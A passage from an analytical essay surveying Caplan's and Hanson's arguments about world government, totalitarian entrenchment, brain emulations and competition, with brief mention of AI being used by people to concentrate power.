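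Clare's main addition to Caplan's argument is a new solution to the succession problem. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army, the police and the surveillance network, with instructions to pursue the same aims after the dictator's death. Error-correcting software and multiple copies could keep those aims from changing. There would be no heir who might have doubts, envy foreigners or want to end the terror. This would solve the problem more completely than anything on Caplan's list, if engineers could build such a system and it followed its instructions.

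*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how very rapid growth could leave one country or coalition more powerful than the rest of the world combined, which would make it a world government in practice. Its constitution might then last for an extremely long time, because it would have no competitors and AI could help entrench it. The mechanism is the same as Caplan's, but this world government would arise faster and less democratically.

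80,000 Hours has since shifted its focus from world government to control by a few people. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, argues that a small group could use a huge workforce of AI systems to seize a government or make it irrelevant, without the cooperation of soldiers, officials or taxpayers. 80,000 Hours now ranks this among the world's most pressing problems, whereas it had recommended work on stable totalitarianism only "sometimes". Caplan's main political remedy, keeping many countries independent, would do little to stop such a group from taking over its first country.

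## Hanson's objections to world government

Hanson thinks a world government could ruin humanity's future even if it remained mild and popular, whereas Caplan fears it would become a tyranny. Hanson has made this case since 2018 in short posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that a world government might one day choose to end everything, decay with age, or forbid anyone to settle other stars. He later added that a very competent government with the wrong goals could be worse than a clumsy one.

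### Collective suicide

Hanson published the suicide argument, "World Government Risks Collective Suicide", around mid-November 2018, just before his reply to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). The post appears directly below the reply in Overcoming Bias' *Sitemap* for that year, which lists the newest posts first.

Hanson starts with a hypothetical person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, the person needs to survive a thousand months. If the monthly risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of living that long is 37 per cent. The risk has to be below about 1 in 1,440 for the odds to be better than even.

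The same calculation applies to a government able to destroy everyone, but over a much longer period. Hanson imagines a future of trillions of years, in which moods change over shorter and shorter periods. An even chance of lasting one trillion years would require an average risk below one in a trillion per year.

One of Hanson's readers put a number on the risk by borrowing the suicide rate for individuals, 13.42 per 100,000 people a year, or 0.01342 per cent. If a world government ran that risk every year, the chance of surviving *t* years would be

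(1 − 0.0001342)^*t*

That gives 98.67 per cent over 100 years and 26.1 per cent over 10,000. There is no particular reason to think a government's risk matches a person's, so these figures only illustrate how a small risk adds up.

Hanson's conclusion is that power is safer divided. Whether this follows depends on how much each government can destroy. Suppose there are ten governments, each with the same annual risk and each independent of the others:

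| Arrangement | Humanity survives 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government that can destroy everyone | 98.67% | 87.4% | 26.1% |
| Ten governments that can each destroy only themselves | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95.2% |
| Ten governments that can each destroy everyone | 87.4% | 26.1% | 0.00015% |

If each government can destroy only its own people, humanity dies out only when all ten have done so. The 95.2 per cent figure is a low estimate because it assumes that nobody resettles the empty land. If neighbours move in, all ten would have to destroy themselves at nearly the same time. But if each government can destroy everyone, one fatal decision by any of them ends humanity. The annual risk is then about ten times higher, at 0.134 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years falls to about 1 in 670,000.

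Real weapons may fall between these extremes. Suppose each of *n* governments has an annual risk *p* of destroying itself, and a chance *f* of taking everyone else with it if it does. Humanity's annual risk is then roughly *n* × *p* × *f*, compared with *p* under a single government. Division is safer only if *f* is below 1/*n*, or one in ten for ten governments.

Hanson evidently thinks *f* is very low for nuclear weapons. In an April 2015 post, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in *Our Future*, he found it hard to see how war could kill everyone unless a civilization needs a large population to keep going. Otherwise, the last big bomb would have to happen to kill the last viable group of survivors. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2022 (*Alien Civilizations, UFOs, and the Future of Humanity*) that even a vast nuclear war would leave some humans alive, and that civilization would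 return within 100,000 years.

That may be right about bombs, but *f* might be close to 1 for a pathogen that kills billions wherever somebody releases it. Hanson's argument is therefore weakest for the kind of technology that led Bostrom to consider a world authority.

The assumption that governments would turn suicidal independently of one another is also generous. Governments that share newspapers, universities and fashions may share moods, and Hanson himself stresses how closely the world's elites now agree. If all ten governments turned suicidal together, dividing power among them would not protect anyone.

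Hanson's readers raised several other objections. One thought it foolish to blame world government for mass suicide, since war is the main cause of mass death and disarmament is the obvious remedy. Another asked why a world government would ever build the means to kill everybody, since nuclear powers keep their weapons ready to deter one another and a world government would have nobody to deter.

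A reply in the same discussion was that war does a lot of damage, but killing *everyone* takes detailed monitoring and control. A world government would have both, along with armed forces to enforce its decisions. This explains how a world government might be able to kill everyone, but it weakens the comparison with moods. An extermination that relies on surveillance and an army would need thousands of accomplices and take months or years, much longer than a passing mood lasts.

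Institutions also delay the effects of changes in public mood. One reader pointed out that a change of mood in the United States has to last about four years to win a majority in Congress. Opinion drifts, and various forces tend to pull it back from extremes. This protects people from a public that turns suicidal, but less well from a small group that seizes control. Another reader noted that "suicide" is the wrong word for a government killing its population, since most of those people would have preferred to live. A government could do this even if only the people in charge wanted it.

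History offers few close parallels. Most of the mass suicides that Hanson's readers discussed involved communities that had lost a battle and chose death over capture. Near the end of his life, Hitler considered the mass destruction of Germany. The Xhosa of southern Africa suffered a famine after a religious mania, but a minority refused to take part and the mania did not spread to other peoples. The Xhosa case supports Hanson's preference for separate societies. The other cases suggest that defeated rulers are the main danger, and a world government could be defeated only in a civil war.

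Better institutions might greatly reduce the risk without removing the problem. If they cut the annual risk to a tenth of its level, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would rise from 26.1 to 87.4 per cent, but the chance of surviving 100,000 years would be only 26.1 per cent. A risk that kept falling would help permanently, so a great deal depends on whether governments become wiser as they age. If the annual risk started at 0.01342 per cent and fell by 1 per cent of its value each year, the risks for all future years would add up to only about 1.34 per cent, and humanity would have a nearly 99 per cent chance of avoiding this fate for ever.

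### Rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, written in the early 2020s and updated in December 2023, Hanson grants that government on a larger scale has real advantages. It makes trade, migration and common standards easier, pays for things that benefit everyone, and can suppress war between states. Among the usual drawbacks, he lists that very different peoples are hard to govern together and that officials who face no threat are free to fight over spoils. He adds that some systems rot, becoming rigid and decaying as they age, a drawback he thinks other writers have neglected.

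Software is Hanson's clearest example. Programmers keep adding features and adapting a program to new machines and customers. They do this haphazardly, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work because it may break something elsewhere, and the program changes less and less. Programmers can "refactor" it, tidying its structure without changing what it does, but this helps only for a while. They nearly always end up throwing a large program away and writing a new one.

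Legal codes become tangled in much the same way. The Roman emperor Justinian had his empire's law simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. Individual animals and plants grow, then decline and die. Hanson thinks most species that have adapted to a stable environment may slowly rot too, while a few that faced varied and changing conditions stay flexible. Empires also rise and fall, and the study of premodern states that he added in 2023 supports the same pattern.

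Other systems keep renewing themselves. Life on Earth as a whole has kept accumulating innovations and spreading into new environments. Industries with many diverse firms also keep innovating, but they innovate much less when a few firms dominate or when governments everywhere impose the same intrusive rules. Hanson's example is nuclear power, where he thinks strict regulation raised costs enormously and held the industry back.

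The evidence on firms is weaker than the rest. Older firms grow more slowly, but the research Hanson cites finds that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age. Firms therefore seem to rot only in the sense that their growth slows, not in the sense that they become more likely to collapse. Slower growth is a much milder objection to a government whose main job is to prevent catastrophes.

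Hanson asks which kind of system global governance resembles and leaves the question open. In his examples, the systems that renew themselves have parts that can fail and be replaced. An industry survives the decay of its firms because new firms take their customers, just as a forest survives the death of its trees. Software is renewed when somebody writes a replacement. A world government would have no outside competitor ready to take over, so his examples suggest that in this respect it would be more like a single old firm than an industry.

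A world government could still leave room for competition among regions. Hanson wonders whether keeping global institutions very simple, with few dependencies between them, would be enough. One reader proposed a central body that handles threats to the whole planet and guarantees human rights but leaves most other matters to regions. If one region's policy failed, the others could carry on and copy whatever worked. This would help the regions adapt, but it would do less for the central body, which would keep accumulating rules and commitments with nobody able to replace it.

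Rot could also set in without a world state. Hanson points out that countries already follow similar policies on pandemics, medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power, because officials hesitate to disagree with their foreign colleagues. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described this as something like global governance without a centre. Members of a worldwide elite meet at places like Davos, want one another's respect and converge on the same opinions. He expected many people to like the results in hindsight. If he is right, governments' formal independence will not be enough to keep their policies different.

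### A ban on leaving

Hanson's fear that a world government would stop people from leaving comes from his work on what he named the "great filter". The universe contains something like 10²⁴ planets, yet nobody has seen a civilization spreading across it, so there must be obstacles that prevent almost all dead matter from becoming life that expands on that scale. The great filter is the sum of these obstacles, and Hanson wants to know how much of it humanity still has to pass.

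In *Two Types of Future Filters* (2018), Hanson argued that even enormous disasters are poor candidates for a future filter, because a filter has to stop expansion from Earth permanently. He estimated that Earth could support life for another 1.5 billion years, while multicellular life became visible in the fossil record only about half a billion years ago. Even a disaster that killed most animals would leave plenty of time for large brains and something like human civilization to evolve again, so he counted it as a delay.

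Hanson called these disasters of "too little coordination", since a world government might have prevented them. In a disaster of too much coordination, a world government prevents expansion for as long as life survives. He did not think this very likely, but he also thought the death of all life on Earth unlikely. He worried about the two roughly equally and did not know whether more or less world government would be better.

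By the mid-2020s he had made up his mind. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he says that the filter still ahead is mainly the risk of a stable, restrictive world government. Cultures have been merging for a long time, and governments have grown larger, more centralized and more capable. He expects this to continue even if the present civilization falls and another replaces it, or if AI comes to dominate society. He sees four places where it could end:

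- Fairly free expeditions reach other stars and found a galaxy of varied cultures. People on Earth may soon have to contest control of their own planet with strange and powerful descendants of the colonists.
- A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilization arises in the half billion years Earth has left for advanced life.
- Expeditions leave, but the government on Earth controls them for ever. Hanson thinks this would be extraordinarily difficult.
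- A world government becomes so entrenched that it never lets an expedition go.

Hanson thinks that only free expeditions can get humanity through the Great Filter, and that an entrenched world government is the most likely way to fail. He seems to have changed his mind because of the long growth of government. His new estimate of the time left doesn't explain the change. At half a billion years, it is a third of the figure he used in 2018 and leaves less time to recover from a catastrophe, so it should have made him more worried about catastrophes.

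That trend is open to dispute. Caplan has pointed out that the number of countries rose over the past half century, and one of Hanson's readers argued that the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the European Union are all getting weaker. Hanson can answer that governments do more than before and copy one another more. But heavy regulation by many governments still falls some way short of a single government controlling every launch site.

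Hanson explained why a world government would want a ban in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, which he wrote soon after his 2021 research on how alien civilizations might spread. He imagines that within a few centuries a strong world government will be managing economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could undo this by letting their populations explode, adopting values that people on Earth find repellent, or building industries that put Earth's out of business. They would also lower the status of the central government's leaders.

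The government could probably keep control inside the solar system. If a colony near Neptune rebelled, Hanson told the Lex Fridman Podcast, somebody could smash it by throwing rocks at it. But orders take years to travel between stars, and colonists there cannot take an equal part in government without slowing everything down. One colony that escapes control and keeps expanding can undo the government's success in controlling all the others. The danger grows with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the power of their technology. A government that values its rules enough may decide that the only safe course is to let nobody leave the solar system.

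The ban would be very hard to keep in a divided solar system, because a single dissenter could break it. Hanson imagines a thousand separate political units. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of allowing a launch in a given century, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would allow one is 63 per cent.

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson attacks philosophers who want humanity to put off projects such as space colonization until it has worked out what is really valuable. Toby Ord suggested waiting for centuries or more, and William MacAskill for perhaps a million years. Although they propose a delay rather than a permanent ban, a delay that long would work only if somebody could stop every group that grew impatient.

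By the arithmetic of the suicide argument, a permanent ban looks doubtful, because a government trying to keep everyone at home must succeed every year and a single successful departure would defeat it. To have an even chance of lasting half a billion years, the ban would need an annual risk of failure below about 1 in 720 million. One reader remarked that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. Another noticed that Hanson treats catastrophes as temporary because life has hundreds of millions of years to try again, and that people living under a restrictive government would have the same time. Hanson answers in the post that once technology stops advancing, a government no longer has to adapt and needs only to stay in control. That removes one cause of failure, but coups, civil wars and changes of mind could still end the ban.

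Another reader doubted that many people would want to travel to another star, because the journey would be slow, expensive and dangerous. Humanity hasn't even colonized the deep ocean as insurance against asteroids. If nobody wants to leave, interstellar expansion will fail even if no government bans it, and opposing world government would not help.

How bad a ban would be depends on what people want from the future. Hanson told the podcast that he would recommend against strong world governance because humanity would lose the chance to fill a million galaxies with life. He also described with some sympathy the opposing argument that interstellar competition could bring back war on a huge scale and would probably change humanity's descendants until people today could hardly recognize them.

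Hanson's ranking of the dangers also depends on what he counts as a permanent loss. He would call human extinction a delay if another intelligent species evolved 200 million years later and reached the stars, though most people would call it the end of humanity. Someone who cares mainly about human beings and their descendants can accept everything Hanson says about the filter and still fear a plague more than a world government.

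### Competence with the wrong goals

Hanson used to take some comfort from the incompetence of governments. Around 2010 he predicted that the world would soon try a stronger world government and that it would end badly. He expected this government to promise more than it could deliver and, with no foreign threat to unite people, to inspire little loyalty. Afterward, many people would vow never to try one again. He advised those who wanted an eventual world government to wait and work on better methods of governing first.

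Hanson invented a system of government called futarchy, in which voters choose a measurable goal, such as a combination of income and life expectancy. When a proposal comes up, traders bet in one market on how the measure will turn out if the government adopts it, and in another on how it will turn out if the government does not. The government adopts the proposal if traders expect a better result with it than without it. Bets on the option not taken are cancelled, and the traders get their money back.

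In the mid-2020s, as organizations began to try futarchy in earnest, Hanson's *Futarchy Futurism* considered what would happen if it spread everywhere. Large organizations are hard to run well, which limits their size. Hanson argued that if futarchy improved their decisions, they could grow, and the world might get bigger alliances or even a world government. A reader added that futarchy would also favor centralization because more people would trade on big decisions than on small ones, giving large organizations better advice. At the time, Hanson was hopeful that a world government might prevent civilization from collapsing if it tied its decisions to a long-term goal that many people held sacred.

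A year later, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admitted that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values. He had previously worried about rot, suicide and a ban on colonization. None of these seemed urgent, because governments of the present kind could not manage a whole world and would probably not last long if they tried. A world government that used futarchy might be able to manage the world and last.

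Hanson fears that voters might give a world futarchy the appealing goal of preserving itself for as long as possible and keeping its residents content. The futarchy might become very good at preventing rivals from arising. Meanwhile, "cultural drift", his term for the way cultures slowly lose the habits that keep a society going, could shrink the population towards extinction while people remained comfortable. Falling birth rates are one of the signs he worries about. One reader thought any goals most of the world could agree on would favour stability, comfort and avoiding risk.

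Futarchy, if it works, would weaken Hanson's own case for less government. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, published by the end of 2025, he explains that he is not a libertarian on moral principle. He favours less government because he thinks that coordination problems are milder than most people believe, and that existing governments are worse at solving them than most people believe. Futarchy would remove the second reason, and he accepts that there would then be a lot more government.

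Hanson found a new reason for caution in the idea that incompetent government can be useful. For most of history, he suggests, governments were too weak to manage much, so societies and organizations had to compete, and competition eliminated habits that did not work. Competent government could let a society get along without competing. That society could use its new powers to reverse cultural drift if its goals were good, but it would decline faster than a badly governed society if they were bad.

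Hanson expects the greater variety to help in the long run, after a painful transition, because the societies that chose well would outlast the others. That hope is reasonable in a world with many governments, but a world government gets only one choice of goal, and if it chooses badly, no other society is left to do better. The argument is therefore stronger against a world futarchy than against futarchy in a single country or company.

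Futarchy may also be less competent than Hanson hopes. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* discusses an objection that several critics have made since 2015, that the markets identify policies that correlate with good results, which may not be the policies that cause them. Suppose a government usually builds bomb shelters when it has private warning of a war. Traders will expect people to be worse off in futures with new shelters, because most of those futures include a war. Market prices would then favor not building the shelters, even if they would save many lives. Hanson and other supporters agree that such hidden factors are a problem. If nobody can solve it, a world futarchy would be less able to entrench itself, but it would also make mistakes that affected everybody.

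Another reader found it inconsistent that Hanson takes seriously the idea that a badly directed world government could lead humanity to extinction, yet has long been relaxed about superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. The reader argued that such an AI would presumably adopt very effective forms of government too. Hanson replied that he separates the dangers that all of humanity's descendants pose from those that are peculiar to AI or especially large in its case. He thinks there are many dangers of the first kind and few of the second.

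This is a fair answer to the question of whether to single out AI, since biological descendants could also drift into bad values and a ban on AI would not prevent that. But it does not make AI any safer. In his post on cosmic conflict, Hanson himself expects artificial life to greatly speed up natural selection and to dominate the future within a few centuries. Dangers that might otherwise have taken many thousands of years to develop could then arrive much sooner, leaving people less time to find out which goals are safe to give a government.

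## Hanson's competitive economy of brain emulations

Hanson's fullest account of artificial life without a single ruler, *The Age of Em* (2016), came before most of his posts on world government. It describes a society of brain emulations, which he calls "ems". To make one, engineers would scan a human brain finely enough to record its cells and connections, then build a computer model that processes signals the same way. If they connected the model to eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, real or virtual, it would talk and work as the original person would. They could do this without understanding how the brain thinks, much as a programmer can run an old game on a new computer by imitating the old machine.

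Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard economics. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he said that he assumed competitive markets as a simplification to get concrete results, and that he was "not trying to recommend this world". *The Age of Em* therefore explores how a world without a ruler might work. It gives no reason to think such a world more likely than a singleton, because Hanson assumed competition from the start.

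### How copying drives wages down

Given spare hardware, one em can become two, which start with the same memories and skills and then diverge. A firm that needs a thousand programmers can find one very good programmer and copy her. Skilled people earn high wages today partly because they are scarce and training more of them takes decades, but scarcity would not keep ems' wages high.

Suppose the hardware, power and cooling for one em engineer cost $10,000 a year, and firms employ 1,000 engineers at $200,000 each. Suppose also that four times as many engineers would each earn half as much, so that with *N* engineers

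wage = $200,000 × √(1,000/*N*)

The first extra copy earns about $190,000 a year more than it costs to run, so people keep making copies. The wage falls to $40,000 when there are 25,000 engineers and to $10,000 when there are 400,000, at which point making more copies is no longer profitable. Each engineer now earns a twentieth of the old wage, but engineers as a group earn $4 billion instead of $200 million. Hanson likewise expects wages to make up a larger share of world income.

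Hanson estimates that almost all wages will fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people whose copies compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds. In the example, almost all wages would then be no more than $40,000. A commenter below Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), apparently Hanson himself, guesses that a typical em would earn about 10 per cent above subsistence, or $11,000.

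Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after the economist who argued that population grows until most people can barely support themselves. Most humans lived this way before industry, and nearly all animals still do. An em at subsistence might work twelve hours a day, but it wouldn't be hungry, ill or dirty, and it would spend its leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Bayesian Investor thought most ems would be comfortable enough that treating them as objects of charity would seem wrong.

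The engineers could all keep their $40,000 if they agreed to stop at 25,000 copies. But anyone who secretly made one more would gain nearly $30,000 a year, so somebody would have to police the limit. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but he thinks it would need strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage. The incentives resemble those in Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, where many actors each do a little harm for a small gain. People dispute whether extra copying does harm, though. The limit would keep existing engineers well paid by preventing 375,000 others from existing, and Hanson thinks most of those lives would be worth living.

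### Growth, clans and cities

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. In Hanson's baseline scenario, an em economy doubles at least once a month, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book.

Today's factories can make machines quickly but can't make workers. In a textbook model where machines earn a third of all income, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26 per cent, because 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. Factories that build computers for ems would be making workers too, so machines and labour could double together, which would double output. The economy's doubling time would then be close to the time a factory needs to produce as much machinery as it contains. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's estimate that this takes one to three months for present-day machine shops.

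Hanson reaches a similar figure from history. Farming societies grew much faster than foragers had, and industrial societies much faster again. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double in under a month and the new era will last only a year or two. So few jumps are weak evidence for a trend, and the forecast is also sensitive to the doubling time. Over two years, an economy grows about 17-million-fold if it doubles every month, but 256-fold if it doubles every three months.

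All the copies of one human form a clan. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages, with each known by a single name, such as "John". Clan members would trust one another more than identical twins do, so a clan could raise money, accept legal liability and bargain over wages as a unit. Clans would specialize in the work they did best. Ems from several clans would work in teams, and employers would copy successful teams whole. Ems called "spurs" would do most of the work. An em would copy itself to make a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur would end, or retire to a very slow speed, when the day was over.

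Firms would be larger and better managed than today's, with lower profit margins, because competition would quickly eliminate wasteful ones. Most ems would live in a few huge, dense city-states, with cooling pipes taking up about half the space. Auctions, rather than planners, could allocate locations and utilities. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to how fast it thinks, and a typical worker would be a "kilo-em", a thousand times faster than a human. Ems would crowd together because, at that speed, two of them more than 15 kilometres apart would notice a delay when they met in virtual reality.

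A one-hour flight would feel like about forty days to a kilo-em, so Hanson expects ems to have very little interest in space travel. While the em era lasted, competition would keep nearly everyone on Earth, the same outcome he fears a world government would impose by force. He would presumably answer that the em era is brief, whereas a ban might last forever.

Biological humans couldn't earn wages in this economy. Those with investments would grow rich very quickly, and those without would depend on other people's support. Hanson hopes that ems would treat humans as people now treat pensioners, whom they seldom kill or rob. But ems would have to respect humans' property for a very long time by their own standards, since a kilo-em would experience two calendar years as two thousand, and very few property rights have lasted that long.

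### Politics, war and regulation

Hanson predicts that strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans, so a world that starts out competitive might not stay that way. A leader could think faster than everyone else and put spurs of itself in the posts that require the most trust. It could also reassure suspicious citizens with a "safe", a sealed space that lets out only a yes or a no. A copy of a citizen would go in with a copy of the leader, look at the secret evidence and report whether the citizen would agree with the leader's decision.

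These tools would do much to solve Caplan's succession problem. A dictator could staff the police with copies of itself. Hanson thinks minds grow rigid after a few centuries of experience, but a dictator could hand power to a copy archived in its prime. Even this heir would not be perfectly safe, because copies grow apart, and Hanson expects clans to work hard to keep their members from becoming rivals. Still, a kilo-em that held power for one calendar year would experience it as the thousand years in Caplan's estimate.

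Democracy would need new rules, because under one em, one vote, a clan could win any election by making a million cheap, slow copies. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed might work. A million ems running at a millionth of normal speed would together have one vote and cost about as much to run as one em at normal speed. However, checking every em's speed would require intrusive monitoring. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many cities and firms, with high lobbying costs. Some cities might avoid this by adopting decision markets, the betting markets central to futarchy.

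Hanson's forecast about war is mixed. Ems would be poorer than people today, which suggests more war, but also subjectively older, which suggests less. Large city-states would probably fight fewer small wars and more big ones. That would be a change for the worse if, as Hanson argued in 2008, rare but enormous wars cause most of the harm. An economy packed into a few hot, dense cities would also be an easy target. Hanson says the instability of em civilization would limit how long retired ems could expect to live.

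Hanson does not rule out a world authority. The variations on his main scenario include "stronger global governance" and laws that restrict copying. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he writes that a world government has long seemed to him "pretty likely eventually", partly because people are eager to decide their future collectively. The em economy could therefore develop under a singleton or turn into one. Hanson's book is a poor guide to which of these would happen, because he works out the competitive version in detail and discusses stronger global governance only briefly.

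### Whether competition wears away what people value

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI examines the objection that competition could take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He calls such a future "evolutionary". His historical example is farming. Although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, they got more food from the same land, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, until nearly everyone was a farmer.

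Digital minds could change much faster than farmers did, because employers could copy the best workers and modify them. An em that enjoyed its leisure a little less might do slightly more work on the same hardware, and employers would make more copies of it. If employers kept making such choices, ems could lose every trait that did not help them earn a living. Assadi mentions an extreme case that Bostrom raised, in which digital minds might lose conscious experience if it turned out to have no economic use.

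In his review for Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how this could happen in Hanson's own scenario. Hanson suggests that many productive ems might accept tweaks that suppress sexual desire. Alexander thinks employers would then give ems stimulants. These have side effects in humans, but an em has no body to damage, and an employer could restore a ruined mind from a backup. A worker on a permanent dose might be unable to let its attention wander. An employer might then take control of the part of the worker's brain that produces pleasure and activate it only for work. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between such ems and machines.

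He calls the end of the process the "Ascended Economy" and illustrates it with a firm that makes car batteries. The firm replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design program and its chief executive with a business program. Automated banks come to own it, and its customers become automated firms that haul raw materials to other automated firms. Each replacement raises profits, but the resulting economy, though vast and efficient, benefits nobody.

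The objection is serious for libertarian economists because their favourite safeguards against bad policies, exit and competition, also discourage humane policies that cost money. Suppose one city forbids employers to drug their workers. Firms can move to a city that allows it, and the first city loses business. Keeping many independent governments doesn't help if all of them face the same pressure.

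A world government could forbid such practices everywhere at once, and Assadi calls it the most obvious way to avoid an evolutionary future. He identifies two others. Independent actors might coordinate well enough to enforce limits without a government, as the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s. They limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them, and policed the system themselves. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

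If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Assadi leaves readers to supply their own probabilities. A reader who sets all three at one half gets a lower bound of 12.5 per cent. If the three are equal, each must be under about 21.5 per cent to bring the bound below 1 per cent. A person therefore needs considerable confidence in at least one of the three remedies to dismiss the danger. All these figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI, and Assadi would multiply them by the probability of that.

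This is far from a case for world government. Assadi, citing Caplan, warns that moving towards one would raise the risk of a lasting global tyranny. He also sees a tension in trying to prevent value erosion, because deliberate efforts are likely to achieve less the more firmly competition controls history. He suggests that promoting coordination among independent states may be more promising than promoting a world state.

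### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks people overrate moral progress. In his view, values change mainly because people adapt to new circumstances. Foragers became farmers under strong pressure from religion and convention, and their descendants have drifted back towards forager attitudes as wealth has made those pressures easier to resist. Ems would be poor again, so he expects them to return to some of the values of farmers, with more respect for work, order, hierarchy and religion.

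Hanson gave Fitch the example of a farming family just before the industrial revolution. If the parents think of their descendants as farmers by nature, they will foresee only that industrialists will displace their children. They could instead send the children to the city to become industrialists. People alive today could likewise hope that their descendants will be successful ems. Hanson grants in his book that parents may disown children whose values they strongly oppose, but he asks them to try first to see the world as their children do. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found some hope in this but still asked whether people want to take productivity so far.

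Hanson also doubts erosion would go as far as Alexander fears. He assumes brains are too complicated for anyone to redesign, so employers could make only a limited set of tweaks. Ems might lose some interest in art, sex or raising children, but he thinks they would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely.

The comparison with farmers is a good answer to anyone who thinks a future must be bad because it horrifies us, since past generations would have found much of modern life horrifying too. But it can't show that a given change is good, because it would excuse any change. Alexander accepts that his values are provincial and says he would defend them anyway.

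Hanson's advice to see the em world through its residents' eyes has force if ems are conscious and still recognizably human, but it fails if competition has removed their consciousness, because they would then have no point of view to adopt. Caplan made a related complaint on Econlib (2016). He argued that the whole analysis tacitly treats ems as just as human as its readers, and that a truly agnostic author would have spent about half the book on biological humans. He estimated that Hanson spent about 2 per cent on them.

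Hanson has since become more worried about changing values himself, and in *Dangers of Competent Governance* he calls cultural drift "our big key problem". His position has changed less than this suggests, because he fears values that make a society decline, while Assadi worries about values that spread even though almost nobody would have chosen them. Competition between societies tends to eliminate the values Hanson fears and promote the ones that worry Assadi. A world government might do the opposite, so the choice between competition and world government depends heavily on which kind of change one thinks is more likely and more harmful.

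### From emulations to other kinds of AI

Hanson planned to analyze ordinary AI software as he had analyzed ems. He wrote the first proposal for the Future of Life Institute in May 2015. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, then sponsored a three-year version that began in May 2016. George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis* gives a budget of $264,525, which includes funding for a quarter of Hanson's working time during term and half in the summer.

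The proposal distinguishes "unipolar" scenarios, in which one actor or a tight coalition dominates, from "multipolar" ones with many influential and independent actors. As in the book, Hanson assumed a multipolar scenario and set out to predict what would follow. In this one, programmers reach human-level AI by steadily accumulating software tools. He planned to spend the first year collecting models of programmer productivity and of what software costs to write, test and adapt, the second applying these models to AI close to human level, and the third preparing the results for publication. He argued that this transition would be easier to forecast than the one to ems, because half an emulation is worth very little, while software that falls short of human ability can still be useful.

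*The Age of Em* depends on ems arriving before other AI reaches human level. Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway there when ems arrived. He based this partly on informally asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level, which at a constant rate implies 200 to 400 years in total. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys with much earlier dates, and that engineers seldom succeed by copying biology. Aeroplanes, for example, do not flap their wings. Alexander was right about the order of arrival. By 2026 AI systems were doing skilled work that Hanson had reserved for ems, and nobody had emulated a human brain.

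The economics of copying also applies to AI systems that are not emulations. When one AI system can do a job, its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows, and competition among suppliers pushes the price of the work towards the cost of running the system. Humans who do the same work then face the falling wage in the engineering example. The argument about growth also applies, provided that AI and robots can do nearly every job involved in building more of themselves. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson makes the same forecast for AI in general, saying that the economy might double every few months or faster, possibly because of brain emulations or "more alien forms" of AI.

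The speed of the change is less certain to carry over from ems to AI. An em could do any job that its original could learn, so ems would enter most occupations at about the same time. Hanson complained on The Jim Rutt Show that *Black Mirror* typically uses an em for one small purpose in an otherwise familiar world. AI systems, by contrast, can be excellent at programming while people still do much of the physical work, and those slower tasks could hold back the growth of the whole economy.

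AI models are roughly equivalent to Hanson's clans, since a few models can supply a great deal of labour. The important difference is that the company that develops an AI model owns it and collects the income, whereas Hanson's clans earn wages, invest and take part in politics on their own account. His world therefore has about a thousand large, independent interests. A thousand kinds of AI controlled by five companies would be much less multipolar, and much easier for a government or a single company to bring under one authority.

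Hanson's psychological predictions depend almost entirely on emulation. Ems fall in love, practise religion and enjoy their leisure because they began as people, and they remain fairly human because brains are hard to modify. By contrast, developers routinely retrain AI models. Alexander's worry that employers will remove whatever doesn't help with the work therefore applies more directly to AI than to ems, at least if AI systems have anything of value to lose. The same control could protect values, since, as Assadi points out, operators could reset an AI whose goals had drifted. But a developer that fixed its models' goals in this way would still have to compete with developers that did not.

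## Law and liability without a central ruler

People who reject a world authority still need some way to stop a neighbour from building a weapon. The libertarian tradition behind Caplan and Hanson has long held that law doesn't need a single ruler to make or enforce it. Tom Bell, then a law student at the University of Chicago, described this idea in *Privately Produced Law* (1991), an article in *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of future technology. He called it polycentric law, in which overlapping jurisdictions or private suppliers of law compete freely. He argued that a state could hire private soldiers and police and still be a state, as long as it kept control of the law.

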